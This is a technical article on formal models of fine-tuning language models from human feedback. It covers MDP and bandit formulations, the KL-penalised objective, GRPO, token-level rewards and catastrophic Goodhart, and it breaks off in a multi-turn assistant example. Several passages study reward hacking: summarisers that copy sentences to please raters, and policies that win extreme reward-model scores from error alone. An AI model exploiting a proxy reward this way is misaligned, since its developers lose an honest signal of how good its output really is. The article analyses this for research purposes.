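# Formal models of fine-tuning language models from human feedback: MDPs, POMDPs and multi-turn settings

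## How is fine-tuning from human feedback written as a decision problem?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program generates text by sampling a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. A network trained on a large body of web text continues documents well but answers questions badly. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of the presidency and stops.

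Fine-tuning is this further training, and one influential form of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer has to write down in advance what earns reward. For many tasks, such as summarizing a text or having a robot do housework, nobody knows how to do that, but people can still look at two attempts and pick the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning from such feedback instead of from a hand-written reward function.

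Reinforcement learning solves decision problems, so applying it to a language model requires specifying the decisions, what follows from each, and when the score arrives. The model gets no training signal about anything the specification omits.

### Markov decision processes and hidden states

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps in an episode (possibly infinite). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, the physics of the room determines the transitions, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of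 a 70°F target and 0 otherwise.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability to each action in each state. The thermostat's policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

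$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

With one decision an hour and a horizon of eight hours, the undiscounted return ($\gamma = 1$) is the number of comfortable hours in the night. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a comfortable hour three hours away counts as 0.73. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Often the decision-maker cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a probability $O(o \mid s')$ of receiving each one in each state. The thermostat faces a POMDP if it has to heat a bedroom and its sensor hangs in the hallway, where the reading depends on the bedroom's temperature without settling it. In place of the state, a decision-maker can then use a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief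 $b$ after an action $a$ and an observation $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose the bedroom is equally likely to be cold or warm before any reading, its temperature does not change, and the hallway sensor reads "cold" 80% of the time when the bedroom is cold and 30% of the time when it is warm. One "cold" reading raises the belief that the bedroom is cold from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%.

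Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which most later papers take as their starting point. They described the agent as receiving observations and did not mention a state. The reward depended on the current observation and action, or on the last four observations in the Atari games. A footnote covers the general partially observable case, where the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations. Later work on language models kept their way of learning rewards but formalised the problem without a hidden state.

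### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability equal to item 1's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, gives

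$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal reward, judges are equally likely to prefer either one. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Chess ratings work in a similar way, as Christiano and colleagues point out, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so developers can set the zero point wherever they like.

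A reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of a language model with its output layer replaced, that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the human comparisons, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the version that became the template.

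1. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised model.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. The team fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to those comparisons.
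4. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the supervised model to score well with the reward model, on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

Fine-tuning produced a large gain in human preference, the measure that the pipeline optimises. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

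The reward in the last step estimates what a particular group of hired people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When the team split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted those four groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. This is good evidence that the reward model learns something the contractors share, but little evidence about what the customers who wrote the prompts would choose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor reading only a prompt may misjudge what its writer intended.

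The 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues already show how an estimated reward can differ from its target. Their summarisers, trained on 60,000 comparisons, became what they call "smart copiers", which mostly lift whole sentences from the article. Contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but liked them no better than the article's first three sentences. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some contractors may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

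### Reward minus distance

Nobody maximises the learned reward on its own. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and this has stayed standard. Call the starting model the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

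Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

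Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which people compared responses, because the reward model's scores mean little on other text. In their style experiments, it also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Ouyang and colleagues, whose reference policy was the supervised model, cite the second reason.

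The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy reweights the responses the reference policy could already give. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores 0.2 above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward. In practice, PPO only approximates this optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to optimize the same objective directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling from the language model during fine-tuning.

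### The single-episode model

All of this can be stated with $y$ as one indivisible response. A language model produces its response one token at a time, however, and the standard formalisation treats each token as a decision. The resulting MDP, called the single-episode model from here on, has these parts:

- The state $s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The first state $s_0$ is the prompt alone.
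- The action $a_t = y_t$ is the next token, drawn from the whole vocabulary.
- The transition appends the chosen token with certainty: $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$.
- The reward is zero at every step until the model emits the end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks the response as complete. At that step the reward is $r(x,y)$, the score of the whole response.
- The discount factor is 1.
- The starting states are prompts drawn from a fixed dataset.

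The policy is the language model. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same list and note that, unlike in most reinforcement learning, the transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness is in the policy. The Markov condition holds trivially because the state is the entire text.

The formulation varies slightly between papers. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses an indefinite horizon, where an episode ends only when the policy picks the end-of-sequence token. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also ends an episode at a maximum length, as working systems must. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the setup as an MDP with its reward function missing, to be filled in from data, which is a fair description because the comparisons are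 used to learn that function.

If a model answers the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris." and stops, it makes three decisions. The probabilities and the reward of 1.5 below are invented for illustration.

| Step | State | Action | Probability under $\pi$ | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the prompt | "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | the prompt, "Paris" | "." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
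| 2 | the prompt, "Paris." | end-of-sequence token | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The return is 0 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Because the reward is zero until the last step and the discount is 1, the return from each of the three states is 1.5. The algorithm therefore has to use many sampled responses to estimate which tokens contributed to the reward.

The penalty can also be split by token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios at each step: $\log 2 + \log 1 + \log 2 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.14, half from the first token and half from the last, and the penalised return is about 1.36. Ouyang and colleagues implemented it this way, applying the penalty at every token, so the algorithm does receive small non-zero amounts before the end. Unlike rewards in the textbook sense,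 these amounts depend on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the state and action.

A discount factor below 1 would favour short responses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final reward of 1.5 would be worth 1.47 at the start of this three-token answer, but only about 0.55 at the start of a 100-token answer with the same score. Yang and colleagues observe that nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma = 1$, and that using a lower value to control length remains largely unexplored.

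Because the prompts are fixed in advance, nothing the language model writes affects what it is asked next. This is one of several ways in which a deployed assistant differs from the single-episode model.

### Where the reward comes from now

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of $r$. Yang and colleagues (June 2026) sort current rewards into models learned from preference data, rules that a program can check, and language models acting as judges. Rules that a program can check have grown fastest in importance. The reward for a mathematics problem can be 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and the reward for code can be whether it passes a set of tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert's book treats it as a standard stage of training alongside preference tuning. The book's main example is Tülu 3, an open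 recipe from 2024 that used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, relied far more heavily on automatic checks and used preference reward models in its final reinforcement learning stage.

Replacing the reward model with a checker changes little in the single-episode model, because both take the finished response and return one number. In the example above, a program that compares the answer with "Paris" would return 1 at step 2. A checker doesn't have to estimate human preferences, but it can still reward wrong answers, as when a faulty program passes an incomplete set of tests. The main departure from a single reward at the end is the process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning.

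### The same training as a contextual bandit

Many papers describe the same training as a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem with no sequence of states. The decision-maker sees a context, chooses one action and receives one reward, and the choice doesn't affect later contexts. An example is a waiter who recommends one dish to each new customer and then sees whether the customer liked it, if no customer's meal affects who comes in next. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the complete response.

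*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves its results for a contextual bandit with the KL penalty built into the objective. Ouyang and colleagues also call their training environment a bandit: it presents a random customer prompt, expects a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Lambert says that RLHF has no state transitions, because the completion never determines the next prompt, and sets the horizon at one step. Yang and colleagues describe the same procedure as an MDP with a transition at every token. Both descriptions are accurate, since Lambert treats the whole completion as one step and Yang and colleagues treat each token as a step.

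## Is choosing tokens one by one different from choosing a whole response?

Every policy gets the same score in the token-level MDP as in the contextual bandit, so the two problems have the same best policy. But the methods for finding that policy can differ, because an algorithm that works token by token can try to estimate which tokens led to the reward. Much of the dispute over the two descriptions is about whether this is worth doing.

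### Why the two problems are the same

Policies that choose tokens one by one and policies that choose whole responses can express the same distributions over responses. A token policy gives each response a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. Conversely, any distribution over responses can be split into token choices. For example, if a policy over whole responses gives 50% to "aa", 10% to "ab", and the rest to responses that begin with "b", the matching token policy picks "a" first with probability 60%, then picks "a" again with probability 50/60, or about 83%.

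The two descriptions also give each response the same score. Because transitions are deterministic, the response determines the whole path of states, and the return of that path is $r(x,y)$. Rewards given at each token instead of at the end would work too if they depended only on the text, because they would add up to one number per response. The KL penalty is also the same in both descriptions, because it splits into a sum over tokens. The penalised objective therefore has the same value in both for every setting of the network's weights, and so has the same gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the objective fastest.

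*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compares a policy that chooses the whole response from the prompt with one that chooses each token based on the tokens before it. The two are equivalent when transitions are deterministic, but not when something other than the model writes part of the text, such as a search engine returning results partway through.

### Deriving the optimum twice

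Fix a prompt $x$ and write the closed-form optimum with its normalising constant $Z(x)$:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective leaves

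$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its score is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The token-level derivation works backwards from finished responses. Let the soft value $V^*(s)$ be the best penalised return available from the text $s$. For a finished response it is the reward $r(x,y)$. For an unfinished text, writing $(s,a)$ for the text $s$ with the token $a$ appended,

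$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

These are the response-level formulas applied to a single token, with the value of the next text in place of the reward. The value is called "soft" because its formula is a smoothed maximum. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the value of the best next text, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the average value of the next text under the reference policy.

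Multiplying the token probabilities along a response adds up their exponents. Each intermediate value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends survive:

$$\prod_t \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - V^*(x))/\beta}.$$

This is the response-level optimum, with $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. The cancellation relies on deterministic transitions. If the next text were partly random, the policy would have to choose each token by the average value of the texts that might follow, and that average would not cancel against the value of the text that did follow. In the derivation by Zhong and colleagues, the difference between these two values appears as an extra term, which is zero for ordinary text generation.

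Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reference policy is uniform, so each response has probability 0.25. The rewards are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$ | Divided by the total, 3.456 | Product of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 1.847 | 0.534 | 0.607 × 0.881 = 0.534 |
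| ab | 0 | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0.607 × 0.119 = 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | 0.680 | 0.197 | 0.393 × 0.500 = 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | 0.680 | 0.197 | 0.393 × 0.500 = 0.197 |

The soft values give the last column. If the first token is a, the soft value is $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^0) = 1.434$. If the first token is b, it is 1. At the prompt it is $\log(\tfrac12 e^{1.434} + \tfrac12 e^{1}) = \log 3.456 = 1.240$. The first token is therefore a with probability $\tfrac12 e^{1.434 - 1.240} = 0.607$, and a second a follows it with probability $\tfrac12 e^{2 - 1.434} = 0.881$.

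Under the reference policy, responses that begin with a and responses that begin with b both earn 1 on average. The best policy still begins with a more often, because it can then favour the better continuation, whereas both continuations of b earn the same reward. It doesn't always answer aa, which would earn 2 minus a penalty of $\log 4$, for a score of 0.61. That is worse than the reference policy's 1.00. The optimum scores 1.24.

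### Equal optima, unequal credit

Both descriptions have the same gradient, but an algorithm has to estimate it from samples. Suppose the untrained policy samples ab, which earns 0 against an average of 1. An algorithm that treats the response as one action lowers the probability of both tokens, even though a and b are equally good first tokens under the current policy and only the second token lowered the reward. This error averages out over many samples, because aa comes up equally often and raises the probability of the first a by the same amount. An algorithm with a good estimate of the value of each partial text would learn faster, because it would give the first token credit of 0 and the second credit of −1 from this one sample.

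The credit assignment problem is working out which actions earned a delayed reward. PPO handles it by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each partial text. A two-token response hardly needs a critic, but in a response of several hundred tokens, nearly all the credit each token gets from a single sample without one is noise.

### Does the training reduce to supervised learning?

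Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, think that describing this training as sequential decision-making is misleading. They call the token-level formulation a degenerate MDP because its states are only sequences of the model's own past actions and because the popular algorithms spread the final reward evenly over the tokens. Generating tokens then amounts to assembling one arm of a bandit, which agrees with the equivalence above. They also make the bolder claim that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, reduces to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In this procedure, developers sample responses from the current model, keep those that a checker marks correct, train the model to imitate them, and repeat.

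GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If two of five responses are correct, each token in the correct ones gets +1.22 and each token in the others gets −0.82.

1. Drop the KL penalty. Samineni and colleagues cite other work in which it made little difference.
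2. Assume that no token's probability has changed much since the model sampled it. GRPO, like PPO, clips the ratio of new to old probability, and inside the clipping range the clip does nothing.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, because it is the same for all of them.
4. Split the group into correct and incorrect responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, all the correct responses share one advantage, and so do all the incorrect ones.
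5. Take the gradient. It raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in incorrect ones, with a weight on each side.

The algebra holds under those assumptions, but it doesn't fully support the paper's title. Policy-gradient methods in general take the form of a weighted log-likelihood, and they differ from ordinary supervised learning in where the samples come from and how the algorithm sets the weights. The final procedure still samples from the current model and lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the version that Samineni and colleagues ran also keeps the clipping and the probability ratios. Step 3 describes GRPO rather than the MDP, since PPO solves the same MDP with a critic that gives different tokens different credit.

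Their experiments compare GRPO with two versions of the supervised procedure, one that trains only on correct responses and one that also trains against incorrect ones. The second version gives correct and incorrect responses a constant weight of 0.5 each, whereas GRPO's weights change with the model's success rate. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

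| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO without KL penalty | Supervised, correct only | Supervised, correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.6 | not run | 82.0 | 83.5 |
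| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 56.0 | not run | 56.9 | 54.9 |

On GSM8K, the two-sided supervised procedure performs about as well as GRPO, including on larger models. It scored 83.7% to GRPO's 82.4% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, and 91.5% to GRPO's 92.1% on Qwen3-8B. PPO scored 81.9% and 91.8% on the same models, so adding a critic didn't help on this test. These results are the paper's best evidence that finer credit assignment doesn't matter here.

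Other results fit the claim poorly. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO beats the supervised procedure by 5.5 points. GRPO without the KL penalty keeps nearly all of that lead, so the dropped penalty doesn't explain the gap, and the constant weights are the most likely cause. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500 problems, scored 40.8% before training, 34.0% after GRPO and 49.4% after the supervised procedure. Samineni and colleagues call the supervised result "slightly higher", but the gap is 15 points, and because the tables have no error bars, it is hard to know how reliable it is.

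They also conclude that current methods may only refine abilities the base model already has. In their experiments, for example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on Countdown stayed at zero under every method. These methods all learn from the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same prompt, and they skip any group of answers that are all wrong.

Their explanation of response length is more original. Models trained with GRPO tend to write longer and longer responses, which DeepSeek's developers interpret as a sign of reflection and self-checking. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the loss, which divides each response's advantage by its length. An incorrect response with an advantage of −0.82 receives −0.008 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.002 if it has 400, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones.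 In their Countdown runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, incorrect responses first got shorter and then much longer under both GRPO and the two-sided supervised procedure, while correct responses grew only slightly. Training on correct responses alone kept lengths about level.

That comparison is good evidence that training against wrong answers lengthens responses. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because the run that stayed short left out wrong answers. The division also doesn't follow from the MDP, since the gradient of the single-episode objective multiplies every token's term by the full reward of the response, however long the response is. If the diagnosis is right, the problem comes from GRPO's loss, and a variant called Dr. GRPO already removes the division.

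### Rewards for individual tokens

When one reward has to cover hundreds of tokens, it can be divided among them before reinforcement learning starts. Zhong and colleagues do this by rearranging the closed form, which shows that the reward of a response equals the sum over its tokens of $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Each term can serve as the reward for its token. In the two-token example, if the first token is a, it gets +0.19, and the second token then gets +0.57 if it is a and −1.43 if it is b. If the first token is b, it gets −0.24 and the second token gets 0. Each response's total is its original reward minus 1.24, so the ranking of responses and the gaps between their rewards don't change.

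Because $\pi^*$ is not known in advance, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with direct preference optimization on the human comparisons and uses it in place of $\pi^*$. PPO then optimises the token rewards, together with the usual KL penalty and a score from a small reward model at the last token.

They back this with a theorem about search. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses have length $H$, and the ideal policy gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner that receives only whole-response rewards may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. A learner that receives the ideal policy's log-probability for each token needs to try at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$. It can rule out every response that starts with a given text once that text's probability falls below $A^{-\xi}$, because adding tokens never raises the probability.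 With two tokens, responses of length 20 and $\xi = 4$, the first learner may need about a million tries and the second at most 32.

The theorem compares two kinds of feedback, though Zhong and colleagues read it as showing that the MDP formulation beats the bandit. One learner receives the ideal policy's token probabilities, which are far more informative than a score and which no developer has. The count of $A^H$ also assumes that the learner does not generalise from one response to similar ones, but a neural network does.

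The experiments are more persuasive. They compared RTO with PPO by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a public preference dataset and testing it on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, RTO won 27.0% of its comparisons and PPO won 19.5%. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, RTO won 20.3% and PPO won 16.2%. RTO also matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data.

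Two ablations show that RTO's gain came from the timing of its rewards. Moving all the rewards to the last token, with the total unchanged, cut the AlpacaEval figure from 27.0% to 21.1%, and giving them at the end of each sentence yielded 23.8%. Another run kept the token rewards but subtracted their sum at the last token, so that each response's total was just the reward model's score. This run optimised the same preferences as an ordinary reward model, with only the timing of the rewards changed, and it reached 27.5%. This is strong evidence that two problems with the same optimum can differ in difficulty.

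The PPO baseline may have been weak, though, because a well-tuned PPO run should not lose to the supervised model it started from. In a separate summarisation test, with GPT-4 judging 100 samples per pair, RTO beat PPO 67% of the time, but PPO beat its own starting model only 41% of the time.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, get a reward for each token without training anything extra. They use a reward model built on attention, which weighs the tokens of the response against one another as it computes its score. They take these weights from the last layer, average them over the layer's attention heads, scale them to sum to 1, and give each token its share of the score as its reward.

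They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged by appealing to potential-based shaping, a standard result that adding $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at every step doesn't change the optimal policy. That result requires $\Phi$ to depend only on the state, but their $\Phi$ depends on the finished response, which a partial text doesn't determine. A simpler argument avoids this problem. The shares sum to the original score, so every response keeps its total reward, and with deterministic transitions only the totals affect which policy is best.

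Even so, PPO won't necessarily reach that optimum. It credits each token only with rewards given from that token onwards, which is sound as long as earlier rewards can't depend on later tokens. Here they do, because each token's share of the final reward depends on how the response ends. Suppose each token in the two-token example received half of the final reward. The second token would then get credit for only half of the difference it makes. If the first token were *a*, the policy would converge to choosing *a* again with probability 0.73, when the true optimum is 0.88. RTO's token rewards avoid this problem because each depends only on the text up to that token.

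In practice, Chan and colleagues still saw faster and steadier training. They compared their method with the usual reward at the end of the response and with splitting the reward evenly across tokens, which adds no information about which tokens mattered. They averaged the reward over all of training.

| Task | Attention shares | Reward at the end | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
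| Summaries of Reddit posts (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion) | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

On film reviews, their method needed fewer than half the steps to reach the best reward that ordinary training reached. On summarisation, the gap was within the error margins. In dialogue, the uniform split captured most of the gain, which suggests that giving rewards early helped more there than working out which tokens deserved them. When they forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, training with a reward at the end often collapsed, while every version with token rewards, including the uniform split, stayed stable. They did not search widely for better PPO settings, so more tuning might have prevented some of the failures. An automatic judge preferred their dialogue model's responses 69% of the time.

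These results are consistent with the GSM8K results of Samineni and colleagues. A critic trained from scratch on right-or-wrong scores has little information for estimating which step of a solution mattered. A model trained on human comparisons, or a reward model's attention, provides additional information. Whether token-level credit helps depends on having such a source, which the MDP itself doesn't supply.

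### When the reward error has a heavy tail

The equivalence also lets theoretical results about distributions over responses carry over to a model that picks tokens. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. They write the learned reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

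They first show that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The construction moves a small probability, $c/t$, onto values above a threshold $t$, which raises the average by about $c$ or more. The divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of how much more likely those values have become.

Suppose rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and let $c = 10$. The divergence is about 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 at a threshold of a million, where the average reward is still at least 10 higher. If rewards instead have a light tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 10 at both thresholds, so raising the threshold does not achieve the same gain with less divergence.

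Their main theorem extends this to language models. If the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some token-level policy has an expected reward above the target and an expected KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit. The proof has four steps.

1. Multiply the probability of every response with reward above $t$ by one factor, and of every other response by another.
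2. Show that this new distribution over responses is as close to the old one as the two distributions of rewards are, because responses with the same reward got the same factor.
3. Build a policy that generates the new distribution, by setting the probability of each token to the share of the new distribution that continues with it.
4. Bound the divergence at each token by the divergence over whole responses, which is the sum over tokens.

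Kwa and colleagues assume deterministic transitions throughout but don't mark where their proof needs them. It needs them in step 3, where they write the probability of a path as a product of the policy's token probabilities, with no factor for the environment. If transitions were random, the new distribution might require some chance events to happen more often, and the policy can't make that happen by choosing different tokens.

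The policy in the theorem behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward-model score. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility isn't, those scores can come from error alone, leaving average utility no better than before training. The authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The closed-form optimum also fails, because with a heavy-tailed reward the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and the penalised objective has no maximum.

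The existence of such policies doesn't mean that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to rise together. The problem can't arise with a bounded reward, such as a checker that returns 0 or 1. They also tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by about 13, a very small gain for so much divergence.

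Light-tailed error alone doesn't make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises utility without bound when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against a reward model eventually made responses worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because the responses that reward models overrate most may also be bad ones.

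## What does the single-episode model leave out of a deployed assistant?

The single-episode model covers only one prompt and one response. People often need several exchanges with a deployed assistant, which may search for information or change files along the way. The short, invented session below violates eight of the model's assumptions.

### One session, step by step

A user types "Update the workshop schedule with the new room." She means the March workshop, which the message doesn't mention. The single-episode model treats the text so far as the whole state, but another user could type the same sentence about a different workshop. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can't distinguish the two users either.

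The assistant searches the user's files for "workshop room". The language model writes the query and a search program returns the results. The same query could return different results tomorrow, so transitions are no longer deterministic. Search results are environment tokens, meaning text in the context that the language model did not write.

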